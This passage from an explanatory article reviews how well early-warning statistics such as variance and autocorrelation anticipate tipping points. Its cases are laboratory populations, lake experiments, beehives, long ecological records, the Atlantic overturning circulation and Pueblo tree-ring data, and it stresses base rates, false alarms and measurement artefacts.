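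Interactions between variables can produce an even stronger false signal. Chekroun and Lucarini examined a two-variable model in which disturbances can grow for a while before they fade. As they strengthened this temporary growth step by step, with every underlying decay rate fixed, variance rose about a thousandfold and autocorrelation reached 0.9997. These warning signs were stronger than those a real approach to a tipping point would produce. Chekroun and Lucarini also derived a test that can identify some of these false signals from a single record by comparing the observed recovery rate with the rate implied by the variance.

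### Change with no pull back

All these cases involve a system with some usual state. Gradual drift may have none, and in that case the equation for small disturbances has no restoring term:

dx = v dt + s dW

Here v is the steady drift and s is the strength of the noise. Statisticians call this a *random walk with a trend*. Each push shifts the system permanently, and later pushes add to that shift.

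In theory, a system whose recovery rate is zero from the start has an autocorrelation of 1 and infinite variance, so there is no further slowing to detect.

Real windows are finite, so the measured values will not be exactly 1 and infinity. With 50 yearly observations and a straight-line trend removed, the autocorrelation of a pure random walk is typically roughly 0.8. That figure reflects the length of the window and would be the same whether the drift had just begun or was almost over. As the window moves, the estimate fluctuates around that level without a lasting trend.

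A further problem is that analysts remove the trend before they compute anything, and in gradual drift the trend is the loss that people care about. For Swedish cash use, they would be left with small yearly deviations from the decline, which are little help in judging how close the last cash transport company is to closing.

Early-warning indicators are almost as hard to use when the pull back to equilibrium is weak as when there is none. Suppose a society's institutions undo half of any disturbance in about 14 years, a recovery rate of 0.05 a year. The autocorrelation of yearly data is then 0.95, so it can rise by only 0.05 even if the pull disappears. The standard error in a 50-year window is about 0.04. Monthly data would not help, because the possible rise shrinks to about 0.004 and the standard error shrinks with it. Detection depends on how many recovery times the record covers. Ditlevsen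 and Ditlevsen describe a similar ceiling in systems that do have a tipping point. If friction is strong, autocorrelation is close to 1 long before the threshold, and a further increase is difficult to detect.

Detection is easier if the pull starts out strong. Suppose a town council strays from what residents want, and elections reliably undo half of the gap within two years. The autocorrelation of yearly data is then about 0.71. If elections gradually stopped having this effect, the autocorrelation would rise towards 1, a change of about three standard errors in a 50-year window. An indicator could in principle detect this loss, provided that the noise did not change at the same time. But comparing two separate 50-year windows takes a century of records, and once elections no longer correct the council, the indicator stays near 1 however far the council drifts.

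## Experiments in laboratories, lakes and beehives

Researchers can seldom tell from a single record whether a threshold lay ahead or how fast the driver was changing. In an experiment, they can control the driver, make a population collapse many times and keep an undisturbed copy for comparison. Since 2010 they have run such experiments on small organisms in the laboratory and on whole lakes, and a 2026 study tested the indicators on ten beehives.

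### Collapses in the laboratory

Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, gave laboratory water fleas less and less food until the populations died out. Four statistics showed signs of the coming extinction as early as 110 days ahead, or about eight generations, and two composite indices did better. The researchers also kept reference populations. These mattered because the fleas' numbers were still settling before the food began to decline, and without a comparison it was hard to tell these early swings from a warning.

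This experiment may not have involved a tipping point. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) argue in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* that the fleas probably went through a *transcritical* transition, in which the population that the conditions can support shrinks steadily to zero. Recovery also slows before this kind of transition, but no jump follows.

In *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system* (2012), Veraart, Faassen and colleagues tested a population that can collapse abruptly. Cyanobacteria, the blue-green algae that bloomed in Lake Veluwe, are harmed by very bright light but shade one another. A dense culture can therefore survive light that would kill a thin one, but it too collapses above a critical light level. The researchers disturbed their cultures slightly and found that they recovered more slowly as the light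 approached that level. The autocorrelation of the cultures' small natural fluctuations also rose. This is unusually direct evidence of critical slowing down because the researchers measured recovery itself, not only statistics that stand in for it.

A later experiment, *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population*, confirmed that cultures of light-stressed cyanobacteria have two stable states with hysteresis between them. The cells adapted during the experiment, so even in a laboratory the threshold may move as it is measured.

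Dai and colleagues objected that neither the water-flea nor the cyanobacteria experiment had located its tipping point directly, and they set out to do so with yeast. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their walls, so each cell lives partly on sugar that its neighbours have released. As a result, the cells multiply about 40% faster at intermediate densities than at low ones. Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each population into fresh medium. At a dilution factor of 750, they transferred one cell in 750, so a population had to double about 9.6 times a day to maintain its size. Dense populations could do that, but sparse ones died out.

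The researchers started populations at many densities under eight dilution factors and followed them for several days. At a factor of 250, all of them survived. At factors from 500 to 1,600, populations settled at a stable density if they began above a critical density, which corresponds to the unstable balance point in the standard model, and died out if they began below it. As the factor rose, the stable and critical densities moved closer together, and beyond 1,600 every population collapsed.

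As the gap narrowed, populations became less able to survive a one-day salt shock. Those at low dilution factors recovered, but those at higher factors died out, although they had also been stable before the shock.

Dai and colleagues measured the indicators in at least 46 replicate populations at each dilution factor, tracking them for five days after they had settled. The standard deviation of population density began to rise substantially at a factor of about 1,000 and eventually more than doubled. The correlation time, which is how long fluctuations stay correlated, grew from under two days to more than a week, but only above a factor of about 1,200. In daily data, this corresponds to a rise in lag-1 autocorrelation from below 0.61 to above 0.86. The standard deviation therefore gave a clear signal a little past halfway between factors of 250 and 1,600, and the correlation time did so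 about 70% of the way along.

Skewness showed no systematic change. The researchers' simulations suggested that the experiment had too few populations to detect one, and that skewness in their model shrinks as the threshold nears.

The yeast results are probably the cleanest confirmation of the theory in a living system. The researchers compared dozens of identical populations on the same day, so they did not need to choose a smoothing curve or a sliding window, and they kept the dilution factor constant while they measured. The method would not suit a lake manager, who has only one lake to measure and a driver that keeps changing.

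### A lake with an untouched neighbour

Stephen Carpenter and others ran the test at two undeveloped lakes in northern Wisconsin. Peter Lake covers six acres, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, and small fish that eat water fleas dominated it. Nearby Paul Lake already had many largemouth bass, which eat small fish.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes how researchers pushed Peter Lake towards the condition of Paul Lake, which they left alone. Peter Lake held 39 adult bass at the start. The researchers added 12 more in July 2008 and another 30 in two batches the following summer. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held about 1,280 young ones. The small prey fish gathered in shoals, as fish do when predators are about, and their numbers fell. By August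 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of algae.

The team looked for warning signs in the algae, at the opposite end of the food chain from the bass. Floating sensors measured chlorophyll every five minutes, and the researchers computed variance and recovery rate from daily values over the previous 28 days. At times in 2009 and 2010, the variance was much higher in Peter Lake than in Paul Lake. Peter Lake's estimated recovery rate was close to zero for most of July 2009, and again until late July 2010. These signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

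With only 28 observations in a window, an estimated autocorrelation can easily have a standard error of almost 0.2, so a rise in one lake alone would be weak evidence. The comparison with Paul Lake, the reference lake, makes the result much stronger, because Paul Lake had the same weather and showed no sign of an outside disturbance. Carpenter and colleagues say they designed the experiment to give the indicators their best chance, with slow change, frequent measurements and a reference lake. However, they tested the indicators on only one lake, and they do not know the precise mechanism of the shift.

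The signals were early in that they came before the transition was complete, but it had already begun. The bass were already breeding when the recovery rate first fell to near zero, in July 2009. To reverse course, a manager would probably have had to remove fish as well as stop adding them. Carpenter and colleagues did not try this and left the question for later experiments.

### Fast drivers and slow drivers

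Computer models had already suggested that the answer depends on how quickly people can change the driver. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010) summarises a fishery model that Reinette Biggs, Carpenter and William Brock published in 2009. The model lake has two possible regimes, one dominated by fish-eating predators and the other by their prey. While adult predators are plentiful, they keep prey numbers low enough for their own young to survive. Once the adults become scarce, the prey multiply and eat the young predators.

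Angling can tip this lake by removing adult predators, and so can building along the shore, which removes the fallen trees in shallow water where young predators hide. Managers can cut angling almost at once, but lost trees take decades to replace.

Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009) reports that how early managers had to act to prevent a permanent change depended on the cause of the shift. If angling caused it, they could wait until ten years after it began and then cut the catch. If shoreline building caused it, they had to begin restoring the habitat at least 45 years before the shift started.

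In the model, the indicators rose sharply only once the shift had begun. The same alarm would therefore come about ten years before the last chance to act on angling, but 45 years after the last chance to act on the shoreline. The indicator performs equally well in both cases, but its lead time depends on which action managers can take.

A second modelling study reached a similar result for nutrient pollution. Contamin and Ellison (2009) compared six indicators in a model of a lake that algae take over. The best one tracked fast fluctuations in the record, and according to Harvard Forest's *Predicting Ecological Regime Shifts* (2009) it gave more than 20 years' warning. Under realistic assumptions about management, however, intervention had to begin at least 25 to 40 years before the shift, so the warning came too late.

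Even when managers can change a driver quickly, the system may not recover. Fishing is the standard example of such a driver. Blöcker, Gutte and colleagues (2023) warn in *Regime shift dynamics, tipping points and the success of fisheries management* that depleted stocks may fail to recover under tighter rules if the surrounding ecosystem has shifted.

Biggs and colleagues recommended that researchers define a critical indicator level at which managers should act, rather than only look for a change in the indicator. *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017) describes an experiment led by Michael Pace that did this in a lake. The researchers gradually added nutrients to the lake while monitoring indicators including variance and autocorrelation, and stopped adding them when the indicators crossed limits chosen in advance. They left a second lake unenriched and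 enriched a third continuously.

The algae in that lake soon declined to about the level in the unenriched lake, while a large bloom formed in the lake where enrichment continued. Pace said the system had detected warnings more than two weeks before the bloom, according to the University of Virginia's *Scientists develop early warning system*. Spatial patterns can also give warnings. In *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) detected rising variance and rising correlation between neighbouring places before an induced bloom, and no such change in an unenriched lake.

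Pace's experiment is the best evidence that acting on an indicator can work. But it doesn't show how much the indicator contributed, because the researchers had no comparison lake where they stopped adding nutrients on an arbitrary date. Stopping a week earlier or later might have worked as well.

The people watching the indicators were also the ones adding the nutrients, so they could stop about as quickly as anyone could. Two weeks is enough time to stop fertilising an experimental lake, but very little time to change farming across a river basin. Lakes can also be slow to recover, and Lake Veluwe took seventeen years to clear after its managers cut the phosphorus. Pace himself made it a condition that rapid cuts be possible, and added in *Scientists develop method to warn of toxic algae blooms before they develop* (2016) that "it would be better to reduce nutrient inputs from the start".

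### Ten beehives

*Varroa* mites and the virus they spread can destroy a honeybee colony within a year or two, but beekeepers can save it if they are warned in time to treat it. An earlier study had proposed computing early-warning indicators from the temperature inside a hive, which a cheap sensor can record all day without disturbing the bees. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested this proposal in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*. They asked whether theory predicts a signal in this system, whether the available measurements could reveal it, and whether it would distinguish colonies that later collapse from those that survive, early enough to be useful.

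The researchers began the first test with a published diagram of how food, toxins, parasites, infection and immunity affect a single bee's health. They found that its loops between different factors all reinforce change, so a bee could in principle tip from health into illness. Nobody can monitor a bee for this shift, however, because any reliable measurement of its health kills it.

They then examined three published models of whole colonies. In each, the colony shrinks steadily to zero as more foraging bees die. This is a transcritical transition, the same kind that Dai and colleagues suspected in the water fleas. Recovery slows as the colony nears the transition, so theory does predict a signal.

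The second test used simulated colonies, in which the researchers knew a collapse was coming. They set the foragers' death rate at ten levels, each closer to the threshold than the last, and checked whether variance and autocorrelation rose from level to level. With one year of data at each level, they found no lasting significant trend, however often they sampled. The trends became significant only with about 1,600 days of data, more than four years, at each level. Collecting that much data from one real colony at all ten levels would take about 44 years, and an infested colony is unlikely to live even the four years needed for one level.

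The third test used real hives. In 2018 the researchers set up two apiaries four kilometres apart in northern Italy, with five colonies in each. They treated one apiary against mites and left the other to become infested naturally. Sensors recorded the temperature at the centre of each hive every 20 minutes from August to November, and about once a month an observer estimated the number of bees. All five treated colonies survived, while four of the five infested colonies collapsed.

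For each day, Proverbio and colleagues computed the indicators using only the data available up to then, as a beekeeper would have to. They then measured how well each indicator's trend separated the four colonies that collapsed from the six that survived. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Indicator | Daily average temperature | Temperature every 20 minutes |
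|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Average temperature, which should fall as a colony weakens, did better than either indicator of critical slowing down. Variance in the daily data did worse than chance because it tended to rise more consistently in the colonies that survived. Reversing the indicator would give an AUC of 0.68, but the reversed pattern does not hold up in the 20-minute data, where variance scored 0.53 without reversal.

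Ten hives are too few to rank the indicators with any confidence, and the researchers treat the scores as exploratory for that reason. With the hives split four to six, an indicator that carries no information will typically score about 0.2 above or below 0.5. Every score in the table lies within that range. The data do not rule out a moderately useful indicator, but they give no evidence of one.

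The alarm dates they report are more discouraging than the scores. They set the alarm to go off when the average temperature had been falling consistently enough for at least five days in a row, and chose the threshold that best balanced hits and false alarms in these hives. In the daily data it went off in two of the four colonies that collapsed and in all six that survived. In the 20-minute data it went off in all ten.

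Proverbio and colleagues are a little more hopeful about the timing. Some alarms came several weeks before the hive's temperature changed abruptly, and in healthy colonies they tended to come closer to that change. The researchers suggest an imperfect alert a month ahead might still be useful to a beekeeper. But nobody recorded exactly when the colonies died, so the lead time is unknown. A beekeeper following this alarm would also have treated every hive.

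They offer several reasons for the failure. Temperature is a poor stand-in for the size of a colony. In some hives it stayed steady for weeks while the number of bees fell, and in others it dropped while the number held up. All the hives cooled in autumn, whether or not they were dying. The fluctuations in most hives were also strongly persistent from the start, so their persistence could not increase much. In the 20-minute data, some abrupt changes in the indicators coincided with people handling the sensors. The mites may also have multiplied too quickly for the slow approach to the threshold that the theory assumes.

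The older experiments also differ in which of the three tests they pass. The yeast populations passed the first two convincingly, but Dai and colleagues did not use the indicators to predict which individual populations would die. Carpenter and colleagues had one lake that changed and one that did not. Two lakes are enough to show a difference between them, but far too few to estimate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate.

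### Systems whose driver nobody controls

Experimenters who study collapse make sure that it happens. In a typical design, at least half of the populations are heading for collapse, which makes any alarm look trustworthy. Suppose an indicator has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, as in the example of the 100 lakes. If half of the systems being watched are going to tip, about 88% of alarms are correct. If only one in 50 is going to tip, about 13% of alarms are correct. The difference comes entirely from the *base rate*, which is how common the transition is among the cases being watched. Experiments cannot establish the base rate for the outside world, and even long records of wildlife, lakes and climate give only a rough estimate of it.

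Experimenters also choose a driver they already suspect matters, and move it slowly in one direction. In a system that nobody controls, an analyst may not know which driver matters, or whether it is moving too fast for the indicators to work. Stable indicators could then mean that the system is safe, or that it is in danger but the indicators don't work under those conditions.

These experiments also relied on untreated reference systems, which a whole country lacks. Drake and Griffen needed reference populations to interpret their signals, and the Peter Lake experiment used Paul Lake. For some questions an analyst can find a rough substitute, such as a similar lake in the next valley, but a country's closest neighbours usually face the same pressures at the same time.

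The largest difference is what happens after an alarm. Pace's team could stop its driver in a day. Cash is declining in Sweden because of the daily habits of millions of shoppers, and nobody can order those shoppers to go back to notes and coins. Parliament could require banks to accept cash, but rebuilding a closed network of cash machines and transport firms would take time. This makes the decline of cash much more like the shoreline in the fishery model than the angling.

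## Records of wildlife, lakes and climate

Monitoring programmes have tracked lakes, fish and ocean temperatures for decades, and some of these systems have changed abruptly without an experimenter causing the change. These records come closest to the conditions in which a warning would be useful, but the driver is often uncertain, the programmes collected their samples for other purposes, and most of the systems never tip.

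### Two papers in three report a warning

In their 2024 review of 887 publications, Dakos and colleagues found 229 that computed an indicator from real data. Researchers reported a warning in 67.8% of these papers and the absence of an expected warning in only 3.4%. Another 24.7% had mixed results from several indicators or data sets, and 4.8% were inconclusive.

The reviewers give several reasons to distrust this success rate. Many of the studies used simple systems or laboratory populations, which show that the method can work but not that it usually does. Most researchers looked for warnings before transitions they already knew about. Journals prefer positive results, so some failed searches were probably never published. Each team also chose its own statistics, comparison data and significance level, so the same record could count as a success in one paper and as inconclusive in another.

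*Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* examines a sediment core that spans the end of two wet periods in Africa, about 379,000 and 6,000 years ago. Both times, the climate began to flicker more than a thousand years before the final change, with regularly recurring extreme events that lasted 20 to 80 years. Hindsight helped the researchers, because they knew roughly where in the core the transitions lay. Even so, they say that flickering and noise make it hard to tell exactly when the climate tipped. People living through the flickering would not have known how often such episodes end without a lasting change.

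Of the 65 indicators in the review, 44 appeared in only one paper. The rarely used ones mostly had positive results, while the three most popular, variance, autocorrelation and skewness, had results of every kind. Dakos and colleagues suggest that an indicator built for one system may suit that system better. Some rare indicators probably also look good because nobody has yet tried them on a difficult case.

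The 67.8% is a share of papers, not a hit rate, and it does not measure how often the indicators rise when no transition follows. Estimating that rate requires records of systems that did not change.

### Tests that counted false alarms

Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016), in *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?*, analysed 126 records of 55 taxa (species or groups of related species). The records came from the North Sea and British lakes, ranged from microscopic algae to seabirds, and averaged 39 years in length. They fitted a smooth curve to each record and marked a turning point wherever the trend switched between rising, falling and flat. They computed variance and autocorrelation in a sliding window a quarter as long as the record. They counted a hit if an indicator changed significantly in the ten years before a turning point.

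| | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Turning point with a warning | 16 | 19 |
| Turning point without a warning | 64 | 61 |
| Warning without a turning point | 90 | 72 |

The hit rate was therefore 20% for variance and 24% for autocorrelation. Only 15% of the variance warnings and 21% of the autocorrelation warnings came before a turning point. Burthe and colleagues also tested whether warnings and turning points were linked in time more closely than chance would produce. They found such a link in two of the 35 records with turning points, those for an alga and for pike in the south basin of Windermere. With a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about two.

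Some of the test's rules worked against the indicators. It counted a population that merely stopped growing as a turning point, although nothing had tipped. It also treated the end of a rise in an indicator as a warning, which may have added false alarms. Such endings made up 76 of the 161 changes in variance. Predators had the most turning points, but observers usually counted them only once a year, too seldom for the indicators to work well. The result is therefore weak evidence against the theory of critical slowing down, but much stronger evidence of how the usual indicators would perform on the records a conservation agency already has.

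In a later study, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) separated likely tipping points from other changes before testing anything. They examined the plant and animal plankton of nine lakes. They classed a change as a critical transition, the kind that involves a tipping point, only if plankton density shifted suddenly both over time and in response to a small change in temperature and nutrients. The density also had to cluster around two levels and show some sign of hysteresis. Only four of the 18 plankton communities qualified, including the plant plankton in Lake Kinneret and the animal plankton in Lake Kasumigaura.

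O'Brien and colleagues then cut each record off before the transition and obtained 44 series that were heading for a critical transition and 242 that were not. They removed trends and seasons with the methods that worked best in the lakes that tipped, which gave the indicators an advantage. Even so, the usual sliding window, applied to one yearly series at a time, classified only 29% of cases correctly. The best method combined several series and extended the window as each new observation arrived. It classified 71% of cases correctly with yearly data and 59% with monthly data, but the uncertainty range around both figures includes 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

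The researchers also tested EWSNet, a machine-learning model trained on simulated transitions. In monthly data it flagged 92% of the series that were heading for a transition, but also 80% of those that were not. A version trained on rescaled data did worse than chance, flagging 12% of the series heading for a transition and 23% of the others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that training the model on data from the lake being monitored might help, but someone who understands a lake well enough to simulate it may not need the indicator.

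Some populations may also do the opposite of what the theory predicts. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe models in which worsening conditions narrow the well and steepen its sides instead of flattening them. Recovery then speeds up before the collapse, and variance and autocorrelation fall. An analyst who looks only for rising indicators would mistake this for improvement.

Marten Scheffer, whose work did much to popularise early warnings, said in the Dutch university magazine Resource (2017) that nobody can predict a shift because chance is always involved. He was responding to a study that had found no unambiguous signals before past ecological shifts. He preferred to speak of "indicators of resilience", which measure whether a system is gaining or losing strength. Dakos and colleagues see a similar use for maps that rank forests or drylands by how quickly they recover. An agency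 with money to protect ten lakes out of a hundred could use such a ranking to choose them without knowing when any will tip, provided the ranking is better than chance.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

In 1968 the Supreme Court of California overturned a conviction that had relied on a probability calculation. An expert witness had told the trial court that a randomly chosen person had less than one chance in 12 million of matching the culprit's description, which the defendant matched. But in a city of millions, several people may match. The chance that an innocent person fits the description therefore differs from the chance that a person who fits it is innocent. Confusing the two is called the *prosecutor's fallacy*.

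In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings argue that research on tipping points invites this fallacy. Studies of famous collapses estimate how often a warning comes before a transition, but a manager needs to know how often a transition follows a warning.

Suppose an agency watches 1,000 lakes, of which 2% will tip. Its indicator has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%.

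| | Lake tips | Lake does not tip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 196 | 212 |
| No alarm | 4 | 784 | 788 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

A researcher who later studies the 20 lakes that tipped will find warnings in 16 of them and may report an 80% success rate, but only 16 of the agency's 212 alarms, about 7.5%, were real.

The indicator is still informative, since a lake's estimated risk rises from 2% to 7.5% after an alarm and falls to 0.5% without one. But the agency must treat about 13 lakes to save one. Treating that many makes sense if treatment means a few extra water samples and a temporary limit on fertiliser, but probably not if it means buying out farms.

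When transitions are rare, reducing false alarms also does more to make alarms reliable than reducing misses. If the agency raised its hit rate from 80% to 100%, only 9% of its alarms would be real. If it instead cut its false-alarm rate from 20% to 2%, 45% would be real. Yet most research has studied systems that tipped, which can only improve estimates of the hit rate.

The lake tests show the effect in real data. About 15% of the series in O'Brien and colleagues' study were heading for a transition. With the detection and false-alarm rates they found for monthly data, about 17% of EWSNet's alarms would be correct, so an alarm would give a manager almost no information. Transitions are probably rarer in most places. Gilarranz and colleagues, for instance, found few lasting shifts among 1,015 lakes.

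Indicators also tend to rise before chance jumps, which may inflate hit rates calculated from past collapses. Boettiger and Hastings tried to avoid this bias by fitting a model of a system approaching its threshold, instead of looking for any rise. The model detected no approaching threshold in 266 simulated populations that had collapsed by chance, but they warn that the method may still be subject to the bias. As a further check, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends estimating the trade-off between misses and false alarms for a particular record before relying on it. If the record is too short to show whether a threshold is approaching, the analyst knows not to use it.

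### When the measurements change

Long records usually combine several generations of instruments. Suppose the temperature of a patch of sea has a variance of 1 and an autocorrelation of 0.6, and early thermometers add random errors that also have a variance of 1. These errors are uncorrelated over time, so they lower the recorded autocorrelation to 0.3. If better thermometers then reduce the error variance to 0.25, the recorded autocorrelation rises to 0.48, although the sea behaves as before.

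The total variance of the record falls from 2 to 1.25 at the same time, which reveals the error. Dakos and colleagues recommend this check for satellite records, which often join data from several sensors. They advise suspecting the instruments if autocorrelation and variance move in opposite directions. The check also catches the false signal that Rietkerk and colleagues produced by averaging a growing number of series, because variance fell as autocorrelation rose. Interpolating between increasingly dense measurements raised variance and lowered autocorrelation.

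Other artefacts raise both indicators, so the check misses them. Rietkerk and colleagues give the example of EN4, a data set of ocean salinity. EN4 fills gaps in measurement, which were common in earlier decades, with the average for 1971 to 2000, so much of the early record is flat. As ships and buoys take more measurements, real fluctuations replace the constant value, and both indicators can rise even if the ocean has not changed.

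Natural archives have similar problems. An ice core records summer melting only when the temperature passes the melting point. When Rietkerk and colleagues simulated such a record during a warming trend, variance and autocorrelation both rose significantly, because warming pushed more of the fluctuations above the melting point, where the core could record them. In sediment, burrowing animals mix the layers, which blurs the record and makes neighbouring layers more alike. If a changing climate alters how fast sediment builds up, the amount of blurring changes too.

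A single event can produce false signals over a large area. In a computer simulation of the past millennium, Rietkerk and colleagues analysed the 150 years around the 1257 eruption of the Samalas volcano in Indonesia. Variance rose significantly across 24% of the Earth's surface and autocorrelation across 20%. Neighbouring places share the same weather, so false signals come in large patches and can cover more than the roughly 5% of the map expected with a 5% threshold. The researchers calculated that in a period with such an eruption, a rise would have to cover 30% of the map to count as significant.

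### The Atlantic overturning circulation

A collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation would change the climate far beyond Europe. Researchers have measured the circulation's strength continuously only since 2004, and may need 29 to 67 years of such measurements to detect even a decline, according to *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic*. They therefore estimate its past strength from indirect measures, such as the temperature of the sea south of Greenland, which has cooled while most of the world has warmed.

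Boers (2021), in *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, analysed eight indirect records of the circulation's strength, four based on temperature since 1870 and four based on salinity since 1900. Boers estimated the recovery rate directly and allowed for changes in the noise, which can be mistaken for slower recovery. Nearly every test showed a significant loss of stability. The estimated recovery rate fell almost steadily from near 1 to near 0 over the century, and Boers concluded that the circulation could be close to a critical transition.

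Climate models did not clearly agree. When Boers applied the same method to 15 of them, six showed a significant loss of stability in the circulation itself and three showed one in the temperature substitute, but none showed both. Boers suspects that the models are too stable because they represent the flow of fresh water in the Atlantic poorly. Alternatively, the temperature substitute may not track the circulation's stability very well.

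Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, went further and estimated a date. They assumed that the circulation follows the standard model of a tipping point, and that its driver was constant until some unknown year and has since moved towards the threshold at a constant rate. They fitted this model to one temperature record and concluded that a collapse was most likely around the middle of this century, with a 95% interval from 2037 to 2109. Their draft, released three months earlier, had given an interval from 2034 to 2128. Panahi, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Machine-learning prediction of tipping with applications to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, used a different method and obtained a window from 2040 to 2065.

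These intervals capture the uncertainty in the date only if the assumptions are right. In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) studied the wider uncertainty, including the effects of changing data coverage and gap-filling methods. They concluded that nobody can estimate a tipping time from historical data, even if the circulation has a tipping point and is approaching it. Boers is a co-author, which shows that someone can accept the warning signals without accepting a predicted date.

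Boers also took part in a study that tried to explain why the models disagree with the observations. In *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025) found that the autocorrelation of temperatures in the eastern North Atlantic began to rise in the 1990s in observations, but only in the 2040s in a widely used climate model. They also compared how much fresh water the circulation brings into the Atlantic, because a low or negative value makes the circulation less stable. In the 1990s, the observed value was 0.1 million cubic metres per second, while the model's was 0.22. The model reached the observed value only around 2050, at about the time its autocorrelation rose. The researchers conclude that the model is too stable and that the real circulation could tip much earlier than models suggest.

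This is better evidence than a statistical trend alone, because a physical measure of stability agrees with the indicator. It still depends on one climate model and on temperature records whose quality has improved, which can itself raise autocorrelation. Shin and colleagues say that better accuracy and coverage partly explain why their four data sets agree from the 1990s onwards, but they report that earlier analyses still found slowing after allowing for measurement errors and changing coverage.

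Simulations suggest that the available records may be too short. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, used a climate model in which fresh water shut the circulation down. The indicators gave up to 250 years' warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring, whereas the temperature records cover about 150. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) compared 50,000 simulated collapses with simulations that did not tip. Two hundred years before the collapse, the usual indicators did not distinguish the two groups, and the strength of the circulation did not differ clearly between them until shortly before tipping.

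Some researchers now look for physical changes that come before a collapse in detailed models. van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, found that the transport of fresh water across the Atlantic's southern boundary reached a minimum before the simulated circulation tipped. When they applied the usual statistical indicators to the same simulation, the results depended on the period they analysed. In an ocean simulation by van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, the Gulf Stream moved 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the collapse. Satellites have recorded a gradual northward trend since 1993 but no such jump. These signals are easier to interpret than a rise in autocorrelation, but they are only as reliable as the models they come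 from.

The United Nations climate panel judged a collapse of the circulation this century very unlikely, meaning a probability below 10%. According to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, none of the newest models in that assessment collapsed before 2100, but the panel was less confident in this finding than in earlier reports. Researchers have since identified mechanisms that should help stabilise the circulation.

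How much a warning signal should change this judgement depends on how much more often it appears before a tipping point than without one. If an indicator performed as well as the one in the lake example, an alarm would raise a 10% risk to about 31%. But a statistically significant rise in an indicator can also lower the estimated risk. Rietkerk and colleagues illustrate this with their simple model of the circulation, which can either tip or change smoothly. A Kendall's tau of 0.3 would be significant against random noise, but in the model it was about five times as likely before a smooth change as before a tipping point. If experts had initially thought a tipping point half as likely as a smooth change, observing that value would reduce the probability of tipping from 33% to about 9%. Rietkerk and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, not as estimates for the real Atlantic.

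Nobody yet knows how reliable the Atlantic signals are, because there is only one Atlantic to study and no record of its indicators before a modern collapse. Rietkerk and colleagues point out that even a fairly low probability may justify an alarm if the consequences are severe enough. They also warn that a false alarm could weaken the case for cutting emissions, even though that case does not depend on a tipping point.

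## Archaeology, markets, epidemics and mental health

Researchers have applied the same indicators to abandoned villages, market crashes and patients' relapses because these events have happened many times, whereas climate scientists have only one Atlantic to study. The records range from ancient building timber to currency prices recorded a few seconds apart.

### Eight centuries of felled trees

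The Pueblo peoples of what is now the southwestern United States built with timber, and the rings in a surviving beam can show the exact year the tree was felled. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) used yearly counts of these dates over eight centuries, up to about 1300, to study five transformations. These came during lulls between bursts of building, when communities broke up and people changed where they lived and how they built and made pottery.

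The researchers removed the trend from each burst with a smooth curve and computed the indicators in a sliding window, usually 60 years long. Autocorrelation and variance both rose before four of the five transformations. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, at least four rises out of five would occur by chance about 19% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. The researchers therefore also measured how consistent each rise was, using Kendall's tau, and compared it with the values from 1,000 phase-randomised copies of the same record. Combining the results for all the periods gave a p-value of 0.0038.

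A combined p-value is evidence against chance having produced all the rises, but it doesn't show that each rise was significant. Five periods with p-values of about 0.07 each, none significant alone, would give almost the same combined value.

Growth in the number of beams may also have produced part of the signal. The researchers analysed the phases in which building was growing, and larger counts are less noisy relative to their size. Suppose building activity fluctuates by 30% around its average with an autocorrelation of 0.6, and chance decides which beams survive. If the average count grows from 10 beams a year to 40, the autocorrelation of the counts rises from 0.28 to 0.47 and their variance grows almost tenfold, even though the society recovers from shocks as quickly as before. Comparing the record with phase-randomised copies cannot reveal this error.

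Unlike the earlier transformations, the final one had no clear warning signal. Tree-felling dropped abruptly in 1217 and stayed unusually low for about a decade. The researchers treated the years after the drop as a separate period, in which both indicators moved erratically. That period was so short that they had to use a 20-year window. An autocorrelation estimated from 20 observations has a standard error of about 0.2, so the missing signal could be due to chance.

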